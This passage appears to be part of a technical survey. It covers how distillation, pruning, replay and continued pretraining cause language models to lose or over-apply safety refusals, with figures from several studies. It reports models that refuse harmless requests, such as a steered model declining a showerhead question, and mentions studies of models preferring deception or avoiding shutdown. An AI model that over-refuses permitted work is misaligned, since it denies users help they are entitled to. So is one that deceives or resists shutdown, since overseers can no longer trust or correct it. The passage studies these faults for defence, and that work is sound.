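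Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how reverse KL narrows a student's choices. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and had both models answer competition mathematics problems. The teacher was quite uncertain (entropy of at least 1 nat) at 18.5% of the tokens it generated, compared with 6.8% for the student.

They then added forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy was above 0.8 nats. Compared with other on-policy methods, this raised the share of problems that students solved at least once in eight tries by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size. So changing the objective preserved more of the teacher's alternatives. However, if the teacher gives a caveat 1% probability and a direct answer 99%, the entropy at that position is 0.056 nats, far below the threshold, so the added forward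 KL would not apply there.

### When the student puts too much probability on unlikely tokens

Matching the teacher's full distribution takes a lot of storage because a vocabulary can hold more than 200,000 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, storing a value for every token takes 303,872 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 bytes for the 256 most likely tokens. Developers therefore often keep only the teacher's top $k$ tokens and rescale each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to 100%.

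This rescaling removes any penalty for the total probability that the student gives to all other tokens, known as the tail. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give an example with 12 tokens:

| | Top four tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 40%, 20%, 12%, 8% | 20% |
| Student | 20%, 10%, 6%, 4% | 60% |
| Either one, rescaled to the top four | 50%, 25%, 15%, 10% | – |

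The student picks an unlikely token three times as often as the teacher, but the truncated loss is zero because the rescaled distributions match exactly. The full forward divergence is 0.335 nats. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that, when the teacher chooses the top tokens, the truncated loss does not push the tail's total probability up or down.

In practice the tail can also grow steadily, which is the opposite error to dropping a rare caveat. Huang and Wei (2026) explain why in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*. The training updates to the top tokens' scores add up to zero, so raising one token's score means lowering another's. Suppose a student gives two top tokens 72% and 8% and the tail 20%, while the teacher prefers the second token. Lowering the first score by 1 and raising the second by 1 takes more probability from the first token than it adds to the second. Once the probabilities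 are rescaled to 100%, the tail has risen to 29%, although nothing in the loss favored it.

Huang and Wei observed this growth in three student-teacher pairs with $k=16$. In one run, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from above 70% to below 20% as the tail's share rose from near zero to about 70%. Their remedy adds one artificial token whose probability is the tail's total, so the loss directly compares the student's total with the teacher's. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 33.4% to 38.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 10.6% to 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 42.2% to 44.6% for Qwen3-1.7B.

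The artificial token constrains the total probability of the tokens outside the teacher's top 16, but not how that probability is divided among them. If a caveat's first token is in that group, the student could shift its probability to a nonsense token without changing the loss. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) describes a related gap. When the teacher assigns low probability to the next word in the training text, a truncated loss leaves that word out, so the student learns less than it would from the ordinary next-token loss.

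Adding the ordinary next-token loss repairs much of the damage from truncation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the loss on new text by 0.11 nats, and adding the next-token loss closed the gap. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, adding it cut the excess drift in the tail to about a quarter, and the drift mattered less than the choice of teacher and student. They also note that several studies found truncation harmless or even helpful, but they cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which the retained tokens held 99.99% of the probability and still left out tokens that were critical for using software tools.

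These experiments measured mathematics, general knowledge and prediction, not refusals. Truncation probably matters little for the first token of a refusal that the teacher gives 99% of the time, because that token is always among the top $k$. If a student loses such a refusal, the more likely cause is that its training never included a request that calls for one.

### Harmless training data and lost refusals

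Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same family that already refused harmful requests. They trained the students on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Half of the loss was the next-token loss on those answers, and half was the forward KL divergence from the teacher. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

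They also varied whether the training text used a chat template, which adds special markers between the user's message and the model's reply. One group of students trained with these markers and another trained on the same text without them. Two more groups, one for each format, had ordinary fine-tuning with no teacher. All the students then received harmful requests with the markers in place. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer.

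| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned, no markers | Distilled, no markers | Fine-tuned, markers | Distilled, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
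| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation with chat markers raised attack success in all six rows. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did too, and raised it slightly more than distillation in three of them. Without markers, distillation was again worse than fine-tuning in three rows and better in three. Distillation was clearly worse for Llama on HarmBench, so the teacher may add to the damage in some models, but it can't be the general cause.

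A teacher that refuses harmful requests gave the students little protection because it received none during training. In the earlier formula, $\mu(c)$ was zero for dangerous requests, so the loss did not constrain the students' responses to them. Replacing the average with another summary of the same Dolly examples would not have helped, since none of those examples contains a refusal to preserve. These results support the claim that refusals can disappear without the training loss reflecting it, but they don't show that averaging is the cause.

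*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier findings that student models can pick up a modified teacher's traits from harmless text it wrote on unrelated subjects.

The students became more useful as they became less safe. Gemma's average ROUGE-L score on instruction tests rose from 22.4 to 30.2 after distillation with markers, but only to 23.6 without them. When half of the examples had markers, the score was 29.6 and attack success on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%. This was most of the gain in usefulness and about two-thirds of the harm seen when all the examples had markers.

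Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without chat markers and then deploying the model with them. But part of the apparent protection came from testing in a different format from training. Students trained without markers also did much worse than the original models when given SORRY-Bench requests without markers. Attack success rose from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma, from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen.

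They also gave the teacher and student different formats, and concluded that the student's format mattered most. Their figures suggest that using the same format for both mattered more. For Llama on HarmBench, attack success was 39.8% when both models used markers, 29.8% when neither did, 13.4% when only the student did, and 11.4% when only the teacher did. One possible reason is that students learn less of everything from a teacher that uses a different format.

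Distillation with markers rotated the models' refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, whereas it stayed above 0.97 in Kadadekar's quantized models. This rotation doesn't fully explain the rise in attack success, though. In the Llama student distilled without markers, the similarity was 0.97 and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts had not shrunk, yet attack success on HarmBench more than doubled.

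### Students trained on a teacher's refusals

Adding dangerous requests to the training data doesn't guarantee that a student will become safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages absent from the training data, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

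| Student | Attack success before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, but every student gave them more often after learning from it. The increase was not statistically significant for Llama, but it was large for Gemma and persisted when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

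A judge model classed about a third of o1-mini's replies as "boundary" cases, which engaged carefully and safely with a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or an unsafe role-play. Another 57% were simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before and cut Gemma's decline in safety by more than half.

Averaging the loss over tokens may have given the boundary replies more influence. If a boundary reply ran to 200 tokens and a simple refusal to 10, boundary replies would carry 92% of the two groups' weight in the average loss, although they make up only 37% of the replies. Most of those tokens train the student to keep talking about the subject. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also suggest that the students copied the wording of refusals without learning to recognize a harmful request.

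The improvement from simple refusals may reflect a student that declines more requests of every kind. The safety tests contained only harmful prompts, so they could not rule this out. Training on simple refusals also lowered accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems, from 70.4% to 61.5% for Llama and from 92.1% to 87.7% for Qwen.

### Repairing pruned models

Distillation can also repair a pruned model, with the unpruned version as the teacher. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained each pruned model on the original model's answers to six kinds of prompt: structured output, calling software functions, following instructions, mathematics, safety and general requests.

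The refusal test used 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, whose harmless prompts often sound dangerous. A program counted refusals by matching phrases, and it agreed with a person's labels on 92% of a sample. The four models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

Repaired models recovered different behaviors depending on the mixture of training text. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Training on a mixture with equal shares of all six kinds of prompt largely restored this pattern. The repaired model refused 59% of harmless prompts after 1 million tokens and 52% after 4.48 million. An automatic planner chose a second mixture, which contained no safety prompts. The model repaired with it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

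Each model does better on one kind of prompt. Given 1,000 unsafe prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them, a model with the teacher's rates would answer 30 unsafe prompts and decline 510 harmless ones. The model repaired without safety prompts would answer 500 and decline 60, which is 470 more answers to unsafe prompts and 450 fewer mistaken refusals. That could be a good trade if the worst answers do little harm, but a terrible one if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

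The teacher and the distilled model are about equally good at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The teacher's refusal rate is 46 points higher on unsafe prompts than on harmless ones, and the distilled model's is 44 points higher. The models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, with the distilled model refusing half as often. Averaging the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of harmless prompts answered almost completely hides this difference, since the average is 73% for the teacher and 72% for the distilled model.

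Here the objective probably did contribute to the neglect. The planner chose its mixture to maximize the predicted sum of six scores, each relative to the unpruned model, with safety measured by that same combined average. After pruning, Qwen still had 80% of its safety score, compared with 4% for structured output and nothing for function calling or mathematics, so other data offered larger gains. After repair, the model kept an average of 64% of its original scores with the planner's mixture and 62% with equal shares. A developer choosing by that average would have picked the planner's model, which refused half of the unsafe prompts.

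Another mixture seems to have produced a better compromise. When Dhoka and colleagues divided the training text according to how badly pruning had damaged each skill, Qwen refused only 9% of harmless prompts and, judging from its combined safety score, roughly 68% of unsafe ones.

### Reporting what a student has lost

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers should publish such changes whenever they matter for a student's intended use. He objects to the common assumption that a student with the teacher's score on the main test has also kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable. For an ability $c$, such as knowing when to refuse, he defines the hidden loss as

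$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of prompts on which the ability matters, $\phi_c$ is what the tester observes from the teacher $T$ or the student $S$, and $d_c$ measures how much the two observations differ. For refusals, $\phi_c$ could be whether a model refused, and $d_c$ could be 1 when only one of the two models refused and 0 otherwise. For the Qwen model repaired without safety prompts, $\Delta_c$ over the 200 XSTest prompts would then be at least 0.46, because its refusal rate differs from the teacher's by 47 points on unsafe prompts and 45 on harmless ones.

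This measure is still an average, but the tester chooses the prompts for the purpose, so a behavior's rarity in ordinary text no longer dilutes the result. Wang cites a study of code models in which a similar comparison found that students behaved differently from their teachers in up to 62% of cases that accuracy scores had missed.

His proposed Distillation Loss Statement has eight items. The table fills them in for the same repaired Qwen model, supposing a developer wants to use it as an assistant on a phone.

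| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Assistant on a phone |
| Main metric | 64% of original scores kept, averaged over six skills |
| Other critical abilities | Refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones |
| How training tried to preserve them | No safety prompts in the repair data |
| Difficult test cases | 100 unsafe and 100 harmless XSTest prompts |
| Losses, measured or not | Refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 97% to 50%; no one checked how harmful the answers were |
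| Accepted losses and intended changes | Refusal of harmless prompts fell from 51% to 6% |
| What users should conclude | The model needs a separate filter for unsafe requests |

Wang expects the objection that distillation always loses something and that measuring every loss would cost too much. He replies that a developer needs to report only the losses that matter for the intended use, and that a narrow, low-risk product may need just a few lines of reporting. He also accepts that some differences are improvements, such as fewer mistaken refusals. Testers can compare a closed teacher's behavior with the student's even when they can't see the teacher's probabilities.

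Wang sets no limits on acceptable losses, because a change that is harmless in a writing assistant could be serious in a medical one. This leaves much to developers' judgment, and a developer who doesn't consider refusals a critical ability could complete the statement without mentioning them. He does not test the statement, so whether it would change which models developers release is unknown.

### Aiming distillation at refusals

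*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) shows that distillation can transfer refusals when the prompts and the loss both target them. The teacher is the student's own starting model with the refusal direction added to its activations at every token. Models steered this way refuse almost everything, including at least 95% of 805 harmless instructions, and one declined to explain how to clean a showerhead.

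The student writes answers to just 100 harmful requests. The loss at each position is the reverse KL sum, taken over only 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The steered teacher favors these tokens much more strongly than the original model does. They include the openings of refusals and words like "illegal" and "harmful". The training program averages this loss over the positions in each answer.

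| Model | Attack success, average of seven tests | Harmless instructions refused | General ability, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 2.2% → 4.0% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 1.4% → 2.7% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 1.6% → 1.2% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The two Qwen models became much safer, while the Llama models improved less. None of the students copied the teacher's habit of refusing nearly everything, probably because they were never trained to imitate the teacher on harmless prompts. A gap in the training data had made other students less likely to refuse, but here such a gap helped. Most of the harmless instructions were ordinary, however, so mistaken refusals could be more common on prompts that only sound dangerous.

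Restricting the loss to 50 tokens also protected other abilities. When Li and colleagues compared all tokens in the vocabulary instead, Llama 3.2 3B's average score on mathematics and coding fell from 44.9 to 41.1. Using forward KL on the chosen tokens gave 41.3. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 100% cut the model's general score by 4.8 points, apparently because, as in truncated distillation, the loss no longer constrained the total probability of those tokens.

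The choice of tokens can greatly affect the result. In one variant, the researchers selected tokens from text written by the unsteered Llama 3 8B, and these were mostly line breaks. After training on those tokens, attack success on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

The method still minimizes an average over tokens, so averaging alone doesn't prevent a student from learning to refuse. But the method needs a starting model that can already refuse, because the teacher is only a steered copy of that model. Li and colleagues tested it on models with up to 8 billion parameters, all of which had low attack success rates on most of the tests before training.

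## Chat models after further pretraining

Developers sometimes pretrain a finished chat model further to teach it a new language or a specialist subject. The new text contains almost no dangerous requests, and models trained on it have stopped refusing many of the dangerous requests they used to refuse. Mixing a small number of safety examples into the new text prevented most of the decline in refusals, though in some tests it also made models refuse harmless requests far more often.

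### Why developers return to pretraining

A company that wants a chat model to know more chemistry may have millions of pages about chemistry but few conversations about it. Next-token training can use the pages as they are. The company could train the base model on them and then repeat the post-training, but this requires the conversations and preference data that made the chat model safe. Developers rarely publish those data, even when they publish the model's weights (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026, *GR-SAP*). Training the chat model directly on the pages seems to avoid the need for them.

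Books and web pages rarely show an assistant refusing to help with a weapon. If a refusal begins once in every ten million tokens, as in the earlier example, a billion tokens of new text contain 100 refusals, and few are likely to be in the model's own chat format. If the model stopped refusing, its average loss on this text would rise by about 0.0000005 nats.

### An early test with Chinese text

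Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, observed that many developers were already pretraining chat models further. To study the effects, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They tested its knowledge with MMLU, a set of academic questions, and its truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers rather than common falsehoods. They also used a classifier to detect toxic text in its replies.

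| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA, English | Toxic replies, English prompts | Toxic replies, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.5 | 39.0 | 20.30% | 24.80% |
| Chat model | 46.6 | 44.6 | 0.03% | 0.22% |
| Chat model after Chinese text | 49.1 | 40.2 | 0.05% | 5.74% |

The model lost most of its advantage over the base model in truthfulness, but a developer who checked only its knowledge score on MMLU would have seen a 2.5-point improvement.

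The rise in toxic replies may reflect an old gap in the model's safety training more than forgetting. The original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, but after the extra training it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Its safety training may never have worked well in Chinese, a weakness that answering in English would have hidden. That would explain why toxicity hardly changed on English prompts.

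Li and Lee also tried methods that change less of the model, including LoRA and (IA)³, which only rescales some of the numbers inside the network.

| Training method | Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | TruthfulQA, English | Toxic replies, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 83.5% | 40.2 | 5.74% |
| LoRA, higher learning rate | 90.9% | 42.5 | 7.97% |
| LoRA, lower learning rate | 28.9% | 43.6 | 0.79% |
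| (IA)³, lower learning rate | 1.1% | 44.2 | 0.17% |

The methods that best preserved truthfulness and low toxicity also changed the model's output language least. With (IA)³, the model stayed reliable but still answered nearly every Chinese prompt in English. Learning to answer in Chinese also brought more repetition. In the fully trained model, the share of repeated four-token sequences on Chinese prompts rose from 10% to 55%.

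### Chemistry text and lost refusals

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals, which Li and Lee did not. The researchers pretrained their own 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then trained each on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which concerned safety. After that, they trained the models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text and sent them harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

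Attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. These figures are high partly because the scoring counts an attack as successful if any of five replies is harmful. If all requests were equally difficult and the replies independent, 20% to 60% would mean that about 4% to 17% of individual replies were harmful. That is still a large increase for models that had almost never complied, even in five tries.

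The chemistry text weakened the models' chat behavior in general, not only their refusals. The multiple-choice tests, for example, require an answer of A, B, C or D. In the model with ordinary pretraining, the total probability of those four letters fell from 86% to 12%, because the model had become more likely to begin a sentence of prose.

When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry text, attack success stayed at about 2% in every model. If each example has 200 tokens and every safety example contains a refusal, a refusal begins once in 4,200 tokens, and losing refusals would raise the average loss by only about 0.001 nats. This small difference in loss was still enough to preserve the behavior. The result fits the log-loss objection well, since training did not preserve refusals when the data contained none but did when they made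 up a small share of it.

### How replay works

Mixing old training examples into new training is called replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took the method apart to find out which component protects refusals. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Their version of replay has four steps:

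1. Choose 500 examples, of which 350 are harmful requests with refusals and 150 are harmless requests that look suspicious, with helpful answers. Keep only requests that the original model already handles well.
2. Run the original model on these examples and store its logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities.
3. For each new task, shuffle the 500 examples in with 5,000 task examples.
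4. At each training step, add the loss on the replayed examples to the loss on the task, and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

The combined loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{replay}}$$

Here CE is the ordinary next-token loss. The second term trains the model to give the stored safe answers. The third term, a mean squared error, penalizes any difference between the model's logits and the original model's. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero removes one of these two terms.

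The program averages the task loss and the replay loss separately and then adds them, so the total is not a plain average over all tokens. If a batch contains fifteen task examples and one replayed example, and $\beta = 1$, the replayed example gets half the weight in the total next-token loss instead of a sixteenth. The extra weight may help, but it isn't essential, since Fang and colleagues also preserved refusals by simply shuffling safety examples into the training data.

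### Safe answers or the original model's answers

The two replay terms had very different effects. The table gives averages over three task orders. HarmBench measures attack success, and OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal using harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
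| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replaying safe answers made Mistral much safer than it had ever been, but the model then declined two-thirds of these harmless requests. Llama already declined most of them, so the increase in mistaken refusals is easier to see on the harmless XSTest prompts, where its refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Both test sets consist of borderline requests, so mistaken refusals would be less common in ordinary use.

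Matching the original logits kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still declined three-quarters of the harmless ones. This kind of replay suits a developer who is happy with the original model, but making the model safer requires better answers than the original model gave.

Training on the tasks alone also cut Llama's over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%, so some of the forgetting was beneficial. However, attack success rose by more than 30 points at the same time.

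The mix of replayed examples also affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral's refusal rate on the harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests was 11 to 15 points lower, while attack success was 1 to 6 points higher. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this on only two task orders, so the best ratio is unclear.

Task scores did not reflect any of these differences. Mistral's code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of training in the table, so a developer who looked only at that score could not tell a model that complied with 70% of harmful requests from one that complied with 1%.

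Similarity to the original refusal direction was no better a guide to how often a model refused. On Mistral, the direction's cosine similarity with the original was 0.98 after training to match the original model's logits and only 0.72 after replaying safe answers, but the model that replayed safe answers refused far more harmful requests. The Llama model that replayed safe answers seems to have learned to refuse in a different way. Removing the refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 71% for the Llama model trained to match the original.

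These experiments used a few thousand task examples, while continued pretraining commonly uses billions of tokens. They show what each part of replay does, but not how many safety examples a longer run would need. Without replay, changing only the order of the tasks moved Llama's final attack success rate between 19.6% and 52.1%, so one trial with one new dataset may not predict the result of the next.

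### Preserving refusals without any safety examples

A model can also keep its refusals when the new data contain none, if the objective discourages large changes to the model. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat lost refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old skills while learning new ones. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

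| Training on GSM8K | Safety examples added | Attack success | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | None | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Penalty on changing internal activations | None | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Replay, matching the original logits | 250 | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The third method, Learning without Forgetting, runs the original model and the new one on the same arithmetic problems and penalizes differences between their final internal activations. It prevented nearly all of the damage without using any dangerous requests.

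The first three rows bear directly on the objective claim because they use the same model and data and differ only in the objective. Minimizing the next-token loss alone made the model lose its refusals, but adding a suitable penalty did not. However, the penalized objective is still an average over ordinary arithmetic text. The ordinary objective failed because it allowed any change that didn't hurt arithmetic, which an objective could do without averaging. The penalty also made the model learn less arithmetic, which could account for some of the protection.

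When the researchers replaced 20% of the arithmetic examples with harmful requests and harmful answers, attack success reached 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting, compared with 3.5% with replay. But replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In runs with 10% harmful data, the replay model declined an average of 14.4% of harmless requests across three over-refusal tests, compared with 3.0% with the activation penalty and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

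### When the original safety data are unavailable

Replay needs safety examples, which someone who downloads a chat model usually doesn't have. Fang and colleagues generate them by prompting the model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. A program discards requests that are duplicated, off-topic, or unusually easy or hard to predict. A second model checks the answers for harmful content, and the researchers replace unsafe answers with safe revisions. The resulting examples make up a tenth of the new training data.

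To test the method, they fine-tuned four chat models on five tasks, including arithmetic and medical questions. Only OLMo 2's developers had published the model's original safety data. OLMo 2's average rate of harmful replies was 0.95% without replay, 0.60% with the original data and 0.50% with the generated data. The generated data therefore worked at least as well as the original data, although this model had few harmful replies to prevent.

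Llama 3 8B had more to lose, and its results show where the benefit came from.

| Safety data added to Llama 3's training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| Aegis, a public dataset | 3.62% |
| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 31.60% |
| Generated requests with the model's own answers | 5.91% |
| Generated, filtered, unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
| Generated, filtered, unsafe answers revised | 0.58% |

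Replaying the model's own answers barely helped. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the answers it had gotten wrong. As with Mistral, copying the original model preserved its faults, and the large gains came from new safety training. The tests measured only harmful replies and accuracy on the new task, not whether the models also began to decline harmless requests.

The BeaverTails results suggest that it is risky to use any dataset labeled "safety" without checking its contents. Fang and colleagues attribute the results to noisy, unverified examples. BeaverTails does include harmful answers, and Alssum and colleagues took their harmful training examples from its dangerous subset.

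More replay wasn't always better either. After arithmetic training, Llama's rate of harmful replies on one test was 0.86% when generated examples made up 10% of the data, but 8.07% when they made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data introduced noise. Another possible reason is a shortage of corrected answers. Half of the method's examples are meant to be corrected answers, but fewer than a tenth of the generated answers are unsafe, so a larger sample may contain a smaller share of corrected ones.

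### Safety data in the original pretraining

If refusals are fragile because developers add them last, adding safety data earlier might make them last longer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave each the same kind of safety training. All the models then had low attack success rates, but the rates diverged after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

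| Pretraining text | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's attack success. Removing harmful text from pretraining made the result slightly worse, perhaps because the model never learned to recognize what it should refuse. Each kind of added safety text helped. Attack success after fine-tuning was about 8% when the researchers also inserted a special marker into harmful passages during pretraining, and about 30% when they added the marker only during later instruction training.

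Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion about refusals. They added short first-person comments to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the document in light of a written set of values. Some models saw these comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never. Attack success rose in all of the models after the chemistry training, and introducing the comments early gave no clear protection.

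Several differences between the tests might explain this. Maini and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text as well as explicit refusals, while Minder and colleagues used 2.7 billion tokens of comments that mostly discussed values. The later training was on arithmetic in one case and chemistry in the other. Counting the worst of five replies also makes small weaknesses look larger. Adding explicit refusals to the comments may not help, since Minder and colleagues found that comments with reasons for refusing protected less against jailbreaks than their standard comments, though they tested this before any further training.

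Some of the earlier model's robustness may also have come from a general tendency to refuse prompts. In Minder and colleagues' tests, it declined 33.2% of harmless prompts. When they applied their own post-training to its base version, the resulting model declined 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal from the pretraining data, so the tendency more likely came from the original post-training.

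*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, with ordinary text generation, safety data gave the most robust results after later harmless fine-tuning when introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Introducing it at the start worked best only with a search method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the marker for harmful text.

Early training may protect general values better than it protects refusals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, making up about 1% of the pretraining text. On questions about deception, avoiding shutdown and similar choices, the model's preference for the misaligned option fell from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the model still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without the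 documents. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

That later training included safety examples, so it was a milder test than training on chemistry text without them. When Minder and colleagues ran the harder test, their models made worse choices in moral dilemmas, but the models that had seen the comments from the start still scored higher than the others. The dilemma scores compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options, whereas the jailbreak scores are based on what it writes. A model can therefore still favor the better option in a dilemma after it has stopped refusing harmful requests in chat.

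## Why small alignment datasets may be forgotten first

Fine-tuning a chat model on a few thousand harmless examples can undo much of its safety training, yet the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because the alignment data, which teach safe and helpful behavior, are much smaller than the pretraining data. They call the tendency to fall back on pretraining "elasticity" and support it with a theorem.

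The theorem's main ratio is correct, but its signs are wrong. Dataset size can't fully explain the forgetting, because models forgot safety tasks more than other tasks even when each task had the same number of training examples.

### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with a probability of one eighth takes about three bits. The average number of bits per token is therefore the average loss in different units, with 2.000 nats equal to 2.885 bits. This lets Ji and colleagues treat training as compression and use the compression rate, the compressed length divided by the original length, in place of the loss.

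Their theorem concerns a simplified compressor. Every text is a string of 0s and 1s, so a dataset forms a branching tree, and each node's weight is the share of texts that pass through it. A model of limited size captures only the top $d$ levels of the tree. It cuts longer texts into pieces of at most $d$ symbols and gives common pieces shorter codes.

### A thousand to one

The theorem involves three datasets. $D_1$ is large and represents the pretraining text, $D_2$ is much smaller and represents the alignment data, and $D_3$ is smaller still and represents later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem states that

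$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to the small dataset changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the large one.

Suppose the pretraining text has a billion tokens, the alignment data a million and the new data 10,000, so $k$ is 1,000. If the new data change the average loss on the pretraining text by 0.00001 nats, they change the average loss on the alignment data by about 0.01 nats. Multiplying each change by the number of tokens gives 10,000 nats in both cases.

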